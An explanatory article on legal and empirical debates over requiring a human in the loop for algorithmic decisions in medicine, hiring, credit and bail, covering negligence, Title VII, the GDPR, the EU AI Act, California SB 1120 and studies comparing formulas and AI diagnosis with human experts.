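# Human-in-the-loop requirements for algorithmic decisions: clinician liability, Title VII disparate impact and the EU AI Act

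## What a human in the loop is and where the law asks for one

A human in the loop is an arrangement in which software scores a case or recommends an answer, but a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. The term also refers to that person. Hospitals, employers, banks and public bodies use the arrangement widely, some because a law requires it and many because they fear the consequences of letting software decide alone. The arrangement can vary a lot, as three everyday cases show.

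A radiologist in an American hospital opens a chest scan on which software has already marked a possible nodule. She looks at the images, agrees or disagrees, and signs a report under her own name. Aidoc, an imaging software vendor, is testing a newer product that drafts the whole report. It was still investigational in late November 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

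A recruiter has 600 applications for one post, and a program has ranked them all. The recruiter interviews people from the top twenty and picks one.

A loan officer at a European bank opens an application and sees a credit score marked "decline". He checks that the name and income match the file, then confirms the decline.

A person formally decides in all three cases, but the radiologist has her own evidence, which the other two may lack. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026 guidance for radiology practices, says that anyone who uses such software should be able to interpret the images without it. The bank officer probably could not work out the score himself. The recruiter never opened 580 of the files, so the ranking decided the outcome for those applicants.

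### Before, during or after the decision

A person can also be involved at different points in the process. At the bank, the officer who must click before a refusal goes out is in the loop. A risk manager watches the refusal rate and can suspend the scoring model if it behaves oddly, but she sees no individual application unless something looks wrong. Engineers would call her a human *on* the loop; *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes such people as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. A complaints officer reopens a refusal if the customer objects. His review may be the most careful of the three, but it comes after the refusal, when the customer may already have lost the flat.

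Writers define "human in the loop" differently. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) counts anyone involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make, including some people whom others would describe as "on the loop". The three law professors deliberately included people who only rubber-stamp decisions, because they were surveying existing law and found that it regularly puts people into automated processes without ensuring that they can do anything useful there. The narrower meaning, approval before the decision takes effect, is better for comparing legal rules because requiring approval is quite different from requiring supervision.

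Every definition leaves open the question of where the loop begins and ends. Crootof and colleagues illustrate this with an elevator. If its task is to move up and down on request, it is fully automatic, because it no longer has an operator. If the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is a human in the loop. Similarly, the recruiter's case has a human in the loop if the loop is drawn around the hire, but not if it is drawn around the 580 rejections.

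Human oversight is a wider idea than having a human in the loop. It covers the duty to understand, monitor, override or stop a system, whether or not anyone approves each decision. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, uses the term for at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. That definition fits the bank's risk manager as well as its loan officer. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines list human-in-the-loop as one route to oversight, alongside human-on-the-loop and "human-in-command", which means control over whether and how an organisation uses the system.

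### Decision support, override and automation bias

All three cases involve decision support, meaning software that gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally decides. In a solely automated decision about a person, by contrast, no human has a meaningful part. Crootof and colleagues give an example from hiring. A candidate uploads a résumé and a video, an algorithm scans the résumé for certain words and the video for signs of personality, and the company rejects everyone who scores below a cutoff without human review.

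The word "meaningful" matters here because a system that supports human decisions can become an automated one, with no change to its code, if the person stops disagreeing with it. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The evidence for this is thin. It consists of a press account of what observers had noticed, with no count of how often officers departed from the score. Such deference is still plausible, and the EDPS proposes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and supervise it accordingly.

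An override is a person's decision to depart from what the system recommended. Formal permission to override may mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had heavy caseloads and little guidance on when to do so. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny by their superiors.

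Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, including when it is wrong. The EU's AI Act names this bias and describes it as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Psychologists have documented the effect for decades, and the European Data Protection Supervisor cites 1999 research in which people followed a system's advice even when it conflicted with their training or with other information they had.

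Reliance alone is not a sign of bias, though. A radiologist who accepts a correct reading has made no mistake, and if the software is nearly always right, she should accept nearly all of its readings. This makes the override rate hard to interpret. A rate close to zero could come from excellent software or from a reviewer who has stopped looking, and a high rate could come from bad software or from a stubborn reviewer. Guidance from the American College of Radiology suggests that practices may track how often radiologists override the AI, both to find users who need more training and to find models that perform badly. A practice needs to know the correct answers to tell which problem it has.

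### Three bodies of law

Negligence law determines who pays when careless conduct injures someone. An injured patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done, and that this lapse caused the injury. That test doesn't require a hospital to keep a doctor between an algorithm and a patient, but it does focus attention on whoever made the decision. If a physician follows an algorithm's wrong diagnosis, Crootof and colleagues think the physician is more likely to be liable than the developer, though they call the law uncertain. Zimmer (2025), in *Defining Role*, states more firmly that in American radiology, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows imaging AI only to assist diagnosis and sort cases by urgency, and that radiologists are legally responsible for acting on its mistakes. There are exceptions elsewhere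 in medicine, such as IDx-DR, which examines images of the eye and gives a diagnosis with no clinician involved, and is covered by malpractice insurance for that reason.

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, it has also barred disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or test that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group and the job does not justify it, whatever the employer intended. Software that ranks applicants can easily be such a rule or test. Title VII does not require the employer to have a recruiter choose from the ranking, and it applies to the recruiter's choices too. An employer may want a recruiter anyway, because a recruiter's pick looks more like judgment than a fixed cut-off score does, and a plaintiff's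 statistician can compare pass rates for the score as for any test.

European Union law comes closest to requiring a human role, through two statutes with different requirements. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) broadly prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, reads this as calling for human review before the decision; where an exception applies, the person affected can demand a review afterwards instead. The AI Act focuses more on the system than on the individual decision. Its Article 14 obliges the provider, the party that develops a high-risk AI system and puts it on the market, to build it so that people can effectively oversee it. For most such systems, a person does not have to sign off on every case. This duty does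 not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, and the European Commission now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include hiring and credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The bank officer, who already works under the GDPR, will then work under both laws.

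### A duty to involve a person, or a reason to want one

These laws differ in whether an institution breaks a rule just by removing the person from a decision. The bank probably does, unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies. The employer does not violate Title VII by that step alone. The hospital does not commit negligence either, since no one can sue until there is an injury, but it may well break some other rule. For example, only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so a system that recommends drugs needs a human to prescribe them. Crootof and colleagues call this a de facto mandate, because the rule requires a person even though lawmakers wrote it without algorithms in mind.

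A growing number of policies explicitly require human oversight of algorithms. The scholar Ben Green has collected more than forty that apply to government, and their requirements vary considerably. A Colorado law on facial recognition is one of the stricter ones. It requires public agencies that use the technology for decisions with legal effects to provide "meaningful human review" by people who have training and the authority to alter the result.

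The law also encourages a human in the loop less visibly, through incentives. The obvious one is liability. As long as courts look to the person who acted at the moment of harm, a developer benefits if that person exists and works for someone else. Crootof and colleagues describe two more incentives. First, a human can keep a product outside a costly regulatory regime. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress exempted some software from regulation as a medical device if it makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. Duke University's team worked with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch, its system for warning of a dangerous reaction to infection, qualified for the exemption. Software that reads scans generally does not qualify, so the radiologist's tool is still regulated as a device. Second, a human can protect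 a decision against the complaint that the process was unfair. In 2017, teachers in Houston won a ruling against the use of secret algorithmic scores to judge their work, because they had no way to check the scores. Such a challenge becomes harder once an official has considered the case.

The GDPR falls on both sides of this division. It requires human involvement, but its extra obligations apply only to *solely* automated decisions, so companies also have a reason to add a person to avoid them. Some scholars have argued that even nominal human involvement would be enough. Official European guidance rejects that reading and calls for someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

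A legislature that imposes a duty to have a human in the loop can require that the person have training, time, information and real authority, though many have not, whereas an incentive carries no such conditions. As Crootof and colleagues observe, a person with little or no ability to affect the outcome can still absorb liability if they have enough nominal control for a court to hold them responsible. The incentive also varies by field. A doctor who signs off may become the defendant in place of the software's developer, but a Title VII claim generally runs against the employer, so a recruiter's signature does not shift liability to anyone else.

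Where the law neither requires nor encourages human review, organizations tend to automate it to cut costs. YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020, some 5.7 million of them through automated flagging. People remain in the loop in hospitals, hiring offices and banks because a legislature or a cautious legal department wanted them there. Whether that is wise is disputed. Some argue that a person must make serious decisions about someone's health, work or credit, because these call for a judge who can weigh the individual case and answer for the result. Others argue that the algorithm should decide wherever it is more accurate, because a person who can overrule it will mostly add mistakes. The most suspicious view is that the person is there to serve as what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has named a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when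 a system they had little control over fails.

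## The case for requiring a human decision-maker

Advocates of requiring a human decision-maker, including law professors, doctors' associations and state legislators, give four main reasons. First, someone must be accountable for the decision. Second, a person can notice facts that nobody gave the model. Third, the person affected deserves a hearing from someone who can understand their reasons and be persuaded by them. Fourth, some decisions belong to licensed professionals, who have duties that software cannot have.

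Only some of these reasons depend on people being more accurate than software. Improvements in the software weaken those reasons but not the argument from democratic equality.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

A human decision-maker can be held responsible for a mistake in a way that a credit score can't. If a loan officer wrongly refuses a loan, the customer can demand an explanation from him, and his manager can discipline him.

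Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, reviewed the literature linking human oversight to fairness and found three claims: that a person can counteract errors and bias, be held legally accountable, and bring empathy to the individual case. They explain the accountability claim through the purposes of liability, which are to compensate victims and deter carelessness. So far, they say, only humans can make amends or fear the consequences. A doctor who reviews and confirms an AI diagnosis can therefore answer for the harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

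This reasoning shows that somebody must be accountable, but not that it has to be a person who approves each case. Companies also pay damages and respond to fines, and a customer can sue a bank over its software whether or not a loan officer clicked "confirm".

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, offer a version that withstands this objection better. They identify two grounds for human intervention in the preparatory work for the 1995 European directive that preceded the GDPR. People should be able to contest decisions about them, and organisations should not lose control of their own decisions, which Lazcoz and de Hert consider the more important ground. On this account, the bank remains responsible throughout, and the loan officer helps it comply with the law and prove that it has done so. They add that his presence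 will achieve little unless the bank assesses whether his reviews have any effect; otherwise, he may be no more than a moral crumple zone.

### Facts that nobody gave the model

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her. One conscientious person looked into the result and found that the flag was a mistake. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story as perhaps the most powerful expression of the worry about machine decisions, then argues against the right it seems to support.

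Taylor's file contained an error, but an accurate file can also leave out information that matters. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher whose student keeps failing. The teacher talks to the student, learns that they have an undiagnosed learning disability or have to look after younger siblings, and offers extra time or a different kind of assessment. A system that had only the marks would have failed the student again.

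A loan refusal also partly reflects the lender's choice of scoring rule. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that one rule may favour applicants with families while another ignores family status, and that some rules use the applicant's zip code while others don't. The same person can therefore get the loan under one rule and be refused under another. The paper argues that individuals have a right to be an exception to such a rule. Honouring that right may not require a human, since a lender could run several rules and set aside the cases where they disagree.

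Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more broadly that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted, and that leaving out qualitative information changes the nature of the decision. This argument was stronger when most scoring systems worked from fixed columns of numbers, because language models can now read a doctor's notes or an applicant's covering letter. They still cannot use information that nobody wrote down. A person can sometimes get that information by phoning someone, but software that asks questions could too.

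The case for human review holds only if reviewers correct more errors like the one in Catherine Taylor's case than they introduce. Solove and Matsumi concede that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output.

### A hearing from someone who could be in your place

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two kinds of value in giving people a chance to object. It is useful because it corrects errors, and it is also valuable in itself because listening to someone's reasons is a way of respecting them, even when the decision doesn't change.

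The most ambitious argument of the second kind comes from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. The usual defence of human judges is that people catch disastrous mistakes that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson consider this plausible today but set it aside because it "will wear thin as technology evolves". They look for a reason to keep human judges that would hold even if a machine judged better than any person.

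Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their case for human judges on democratic equality. In a democracy, nobody belongs to a permanent class of judges, so those who decide should be open to the same kind of decision themselves. They call this role-reversibility, meaning that judge and judged could in principle swap places. A juror who could one day be the defendant thinks "there but for the grace of God go I". Role-reversibility also makes a verdict a form of self-government, because the people applying the law live under it too. An AI judge cannot go to prison or lose its home, so it fails the test however accurate it is.

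Their main example is the criminal jury. They don't claim that anyone invented juries for this reason, but they think it explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep juries. In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. They regard mercy as central to a humane legal system and as impossible to automate, even in principle.

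Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. Human judges may need to be vulnerable to their own rulings because otherwise they might be callous or favour their own class. If software could avoid those faults without being vulnerable, the requirement would lose its purpose. The dispute therefore depends on whether role-reversibility matters for its effects or for its own sake.

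The argument is also weaker outside the courtroom. A loan officer has probably applied for a loan and a recruiter has certainly applied for a job, so both pass the test. But a bank does not exercise public power on behalf of its customers, and it is hard to see why democratic self-rule should determine who reads a credit application.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, make a more modest but broader demand. They want individuals in the United States to have a right to challenge significant AI decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. *Challenging the Machine* notes that the Constitution already requires many government decisions to be open to challenge, such as those about veterans' benefits and assessments of a disabled person's medical needs. Kaminski and Urban would extend this principle to private decisions.

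They classify designs for a right to contest by whether the right consists of precise rules or open-ended standards, and by whether it concentrates on procedure or also gives people substantive rights. A law that only sets deadlines for handling complaints would be precise and procedural, while one that also says when the complainant must win would also give a substantive right. Their examples include the GDPR's right to contest and the American system for disputing credit card charges.

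A right to contest an algorithmic decision does not require a human in the loop. If the only argument for human involvement is that people deserve a hearing, a complaints officer who reopens refusals is enough, provided the review comes soon enough for a reversal to help the person refused.

### Duties that come with a licence

One argument for requiring a human decision-maker is that refusing a patient treatment is a professional act, which only a professional should perform. A doctor's licence brings personal duties of competence and loyalty to patients, whatever an employer would prefer, and a medical board can take the licence away. A software company also has legal duties, but its program has no licence to lose and no professional conscience to weigh against a sales target.

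California wrote this requirement into law for health insurers with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024 and which took effect in January 2025. It governs utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether the treatment a doctor has requested is medically necessary. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. Software may still assist with the review, but the qualified professional must make the decision, as Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains. Insurers that use AI for this work also have duties concerning clinical criteria, discrimination, transparency and auditability, according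 to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024).

The bill is stricter by design about denying or modifying requests than about approving them. It reserves denials and modifications for clinicians but envisages that other health plan staff may approve requests.

Senator Becker, the bill's sponsor, said that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs", the Mountain View Voice reported. Tanya Spirtos, president of the California Medical Association, spoke of the "expertise and compassion of a trained physician" in a statement that the California State Senate published. Supporters could also draw on widespread anger at insurers, which had denied about a quarter of all health claims in California in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025).

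Doctors have an interest in requiring a human decision-maker. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, and the next year it sponsored a bill to stop chatbots from misleading patients into thinking they are dealing with a licensed professional. Some suspicion is warranted when a profession asks the law to reserve work for its members, even when the profession is right. A licence is evidence that a doctor can judge a case properly, but not that the insurer gave her time to do so. That is an obvious worry when insurers face class actions over AI denials.

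### Huq's reply: a better machine instead

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the possible grounds for a right to a human decision and concluded that none justifies such a right in general. He wrote mainly about state decisions, such as those on welfare and bail, and did not defend the tools then in use, many of which he called highly flawed.

Huq's central objection is that human reviewers make mistakes too. Where people and software can do the same task, he argues, software often makes fewer errors, and a reviewer who corrects some of them will introduce others. He cites the federal sentencing guidelines in the United States, which worked like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow them. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found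 wider racial disparities. Huq concedes that a disparity alone does not prove that a sentence was wrong, so the example is suggestive at best.

Reviewing only refusals, as California does, could limit the damage, but Huq objects to this too. Alongside the "Catherine Taylors", whom the system wrongly refused, he imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", whom it rightly refused and who appeal anyway. The reviewer has no easy way to tell the true stories from the false ones. Money and education are probably better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents who successfully contest their children's low but accurate grades. Mistaken reversals also do harm, since in welfare, for example, the money could have gone to someone in need.

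Huq also doubts that new facts will often be relevant. If the law makes a benefit depend on a fixed list of facts, no other fact counts, whether a person or an algorithm decides. If the data omit a fact that does count, the agency should correct the system for everyone instead of fixing individual decisions on appeal.

He is no more persuaded by the arguments from dignity. A welfare claimant who has to describe her failings to a hurried official may feel more humiliated than one who deals with a machine. He also argues that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it.

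Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance, and it should respect due process, privacy and equality. He admits that someone still has to work out what the last three requirements mean. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses his conclusion and restates it as a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them.

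### What defenders can answer

Huq accepts that machines should not decide where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision involves a moral judgment. Defenders of the requirement can reply that these exceptions cover a great many of the disputed cases. A bail algorithm may estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, but someone must still decide what chance justifies detaining him. Medical necessity is similar, because it involves a view of how much benefit makes a treatment worth having. Huq could respond that a legislature should set such thresholds once, for everybody. That works better for bail scores than for medicine, where the relevant benefit differs from patient to patient.

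Defenders can also argue for both individual review and a better system. Kaminski and Urban ask for a right to contest in addition to general regulation, and even Huq allows that individual reviews might help to detect systemic faults. His proposal would do little for Catherine Taylor if the system that failed her is accurate overall. He replies that an error is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, since criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. However, those courts also hear appeals, which are a form of individual review.

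If software became more accurate than any reviewer, even on unusual cases, the argument about missing facts would fail, and so would the part of the licensing argument that rests on doctors' expertise. Accountability would still be needed, although a company could provide much of it without a person in each decision. The role-reversibility argument would be unaffected. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say it gives a reason to keep human judgment even if machines become "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense".

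Huq says the least against this kind of claim. In a footnote on a related idea, that the state's legitimacy depends on citizens taking part in legal decisions in person, he writes that he cannot fully respond because he offers no complete theory of legitimacy. He does not find the idea compelling. No study of error rates could settle that disagreement. But anyone who would keep a less accurate human judge for the sake of democratic equality has to accept some additional wrongful convictions, and ought to say how many would be too many.

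## The case for letting the algorithm decide

Supporters of letting the algorithm decide think that a person who can overrule a good algorithm will usually reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones. Unlike the democratic argument for human judges, this claim depends largely on error rates, which psychologists began measuring more than seventy years ago.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

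In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert such as a psychiatrist or a parole officer weighs the facts in his head. In statistical prediction, a formula combines them the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would stay out of jail on parole, and the experts almost never beat the formula.

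In one early comparison, hospital staff and an equation each predicted which psychiatric patients would improve after shock therapy. The equation did much better, even though the staff probably had an unfair advantage, since a staff meeting also judged how well the treatment had worked. The equation's inputs were impressions of the kind that psychiatrists formed every day. The psychiatrists had noticed useful things about their patients, but the equation combined those observations more accurately.

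Meehl wrote in a preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that later studies "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way". A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 of these studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal, which still favours the formula because it is cheaper.

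The gap is wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, combined 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. Each study compared a formula with experts who had about the same information, and often more. The table gives the average correlation between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 means a useless forecast and 1 a perfect one.

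| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| College grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts'. Neither method predicts performance very well, though. Squaring the correlations shows that the formula accounted for about 19% of the variation in performance and the experts for about 8%. The formula's advantage also disappeared for two of the outcomes under the strictest correction for overfitting, the tendency of a formula to look best on the data used to build it.

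Kuncel and colleagues attribute the experts' poor results mainly to inconsistency. A recruiter may give great weight to work history for one candidate and very little for the next. Earlier researchers had built formulas that applied each expert's average weighting of the facts, and these formulas consistently predicted better than the experts they copied. The formulas should have done worse if the experts' departures from their usual weighting reflected insight.

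Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) observe that practitioners and policy makers seldom use formulas to combine information about candidates, despite robust evidence for doing so.

The research has two weaknesses as a guide to human review. Literature reviews that pool studies from medicine, finance and education mostly report overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the mistakes were missed diseases or false alarms. Most of the studies also compare an expert with a formula, whereas a human in the loop sees the formula's answer and then decides whether to change it.

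### Hiring managers who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, uses records from 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs and had introduced an online test at different times in different places. The test covered technical skills, personality, reasoning and how applicants would handle situations at work, and rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

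These jobs had high turnover, so the economists judged a hire mainly by how long the worker stayed. After a site introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. The economists then counted exceptions, such as a manager hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. When managers faced similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, those workers should have stayed longer.

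The economists also looked at green applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired later. These workers stayed longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them. In the firms that recorded output, the economists found no sign that managers were sacrificing length of service to get faster workers.

The study did not randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test, so a difficult workplace could conceivably have caused both the exceptions and the early departures. Managers may also have made some exceptions only because the green applicant had already taken another job. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers mostly overruled the test for good reasons. It is weaker evidence about hiring a surgeon or a head of research, where a company makes few hires and has no quick measure of success.

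### Bail judges in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, examined more consequential decisions, those judges make about whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The study used records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's current charge, record and age, but not race.

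Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court. In a simulation, using the algorithm could have cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances.

These figures are hard to verify because researchers can observe how a defendant behaves only if a judge released him. Suppose the algorithm classifies a jailed man as safe to release. It may be right, or the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that was not in the file. Nobody can check whether he would have missed his court date, because he was never released.

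The researchers made use of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although the court's rota gives them similar cases. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge 80. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are known, so the researchers could let the algorithm jail the 10 riskiest and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, without guessing what jailed people would have done. The algorithm chose better.

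That method can only add people to the jail, but the headline figures also depend on releasing defendants whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to assume that these defendants would behave like released defendants with similar files. They tested how wrong this assumption would have to be to erase the gains and concluded that it would have to be very wrong. The gains are still simulated, on the assumption that courts would follow the algorithm every time.

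### MAI-DxO against doctors

Both studies used tools that look primitive by 2026 standards. The hiring test and the bail algorithm worked from fixed lists of facts, and people had to decide which facts to collect. Language models can now collect some of the facts.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a medical case step by step. It requests the patient's history, orders a test and uses the result to choose the next step. Most medical AI receives all the information at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

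Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain the design in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each began with a few sentences about the patient. A language model called the Gatekeeper had the full file and revealed a finding only if the doctor or the AI asked for it. If either ordered a test the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Another model graded the final diagnosis against the published answer, and doctors checked a sample of its grades.

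MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without this panel, the model identified an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel's early questions included whether the patient had swallowed any sanitizer, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795.

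In the 2025 version, 21 general physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 20% on the most recent cases without being able to look anything up. In the *Science* study, the doctors had reference materials and scored 36%, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

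These are very large gaps, but the comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because a general physician who met one of the journal's cases would normally refer the patient to a specialist or ask a colleague. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that none of the journal patients was healthy, so they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. That is a serious limitation for software that might one day assess everybody who walks into a clinic. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation also did not establish whether patients would recover any better. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

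Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, included real emergency patients. OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, gave a correct or very close diagnosis in 67% of early emergency cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians (Rock-Torcivia, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, 2026). The model worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see and hear the patient (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

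The two studies make it hard to argue that a general physician's diagnosis is safer than a good system's. They do not show what would happen if the physician reviewed the system's diagnosis and could change it.

### When overriding helps

The effect of review depends on how many of the reviewer's overrides are right. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer overrides 80 decisions, correcting 30 errors but reversing 50 correct decisions, so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 120.

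This reviewer finds almost four times as many errors as she would by picking 80 cases at random, which would turn up about 8. She still does more harm than good, because only 37.5% of her overrides are right. If all errors are equally serious, overrides help only when more than half of them correct real errors.

Human review is less likely to help as the tool improves. If the tool made only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who overrode 80 would fix at most 10 and spoil at least 70 correct ones. She would have to override fewer than 20 to have any chance of reducing the total number of errors. A hospital that keeps improving its software while the same doctor reviews it with the same habits should expect the review to eventually add more errors than it removes.

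However, some errors often do more harm than others, so a reviewer can reduce overall harm even if most of her overrides are wrong. Let *f* be the harm she prevents by fixing an error, *s* the harm she does by changing a correct decision, and *p* the share of her overrides that fix errors. Overriding helps when *p* × *f* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *s*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *s* / (*f* + *s*).

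Suppose an insurer's doctor reviews only the software's refusals, and wrongly refusing a treatment does four times as much harm as wrongly approving one. Then *f*, the harm prevented by fixing an error, is 4, and *s*, the harm caused by spoiling a correct decision, is 1. Her overrides reduce harm overall if more than 20% of them are right. The reviewer who fixed 30 errors and spoiled 50 correct decisions would now prevent 120 units of harm and cause 50. On these assumptions, it makes good sense for California's law to require clinicians to make refusals but not approvals.

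When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also spot the algorithm's error without fixing it. For example, a doctor may rightly reject the software's diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one.

The arithmetic shows that a list of errors caught by reviewers proves very little unless someone also counts the correct decisions they reversed. It doesn't show that reviewers generally do harm. That depends on how often real reviewers are right when they override the algorithm, which experimenters have measured by giving people AI advice and recording when they depart from it.

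### Inspecting an algorithm for discrimination

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that bias may be easier to police in an algorithm than in a human. Many people, however, see a human reviewer as protection against a biased machine and would accept some loss of accuracy to avoid unfair treatment.

The argument starts from how hard it is to prove that a person discriminated. A recruiter who rejects a Black applicant can say that someone else seemed a better fit. He may be lying, or he may not know that race influenced him. A court cannot rerun his decision with a white applicant and everything else unchanged.

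An investigator can test software by submitting the same application a thousand times and altering only the name or the postcode. She can also examine which outcome the builders chose for it to predict, which facts they let it use and which past cases they trained it on. If they chose managers' ratings, for instance, and the managers were prejudiced, she can identify that choice and ask for a different target. The bail researchers similarly adjusted their algorithm to jail fewer Black and Hispanic defendants, and found that it could still reduce missed court dates.

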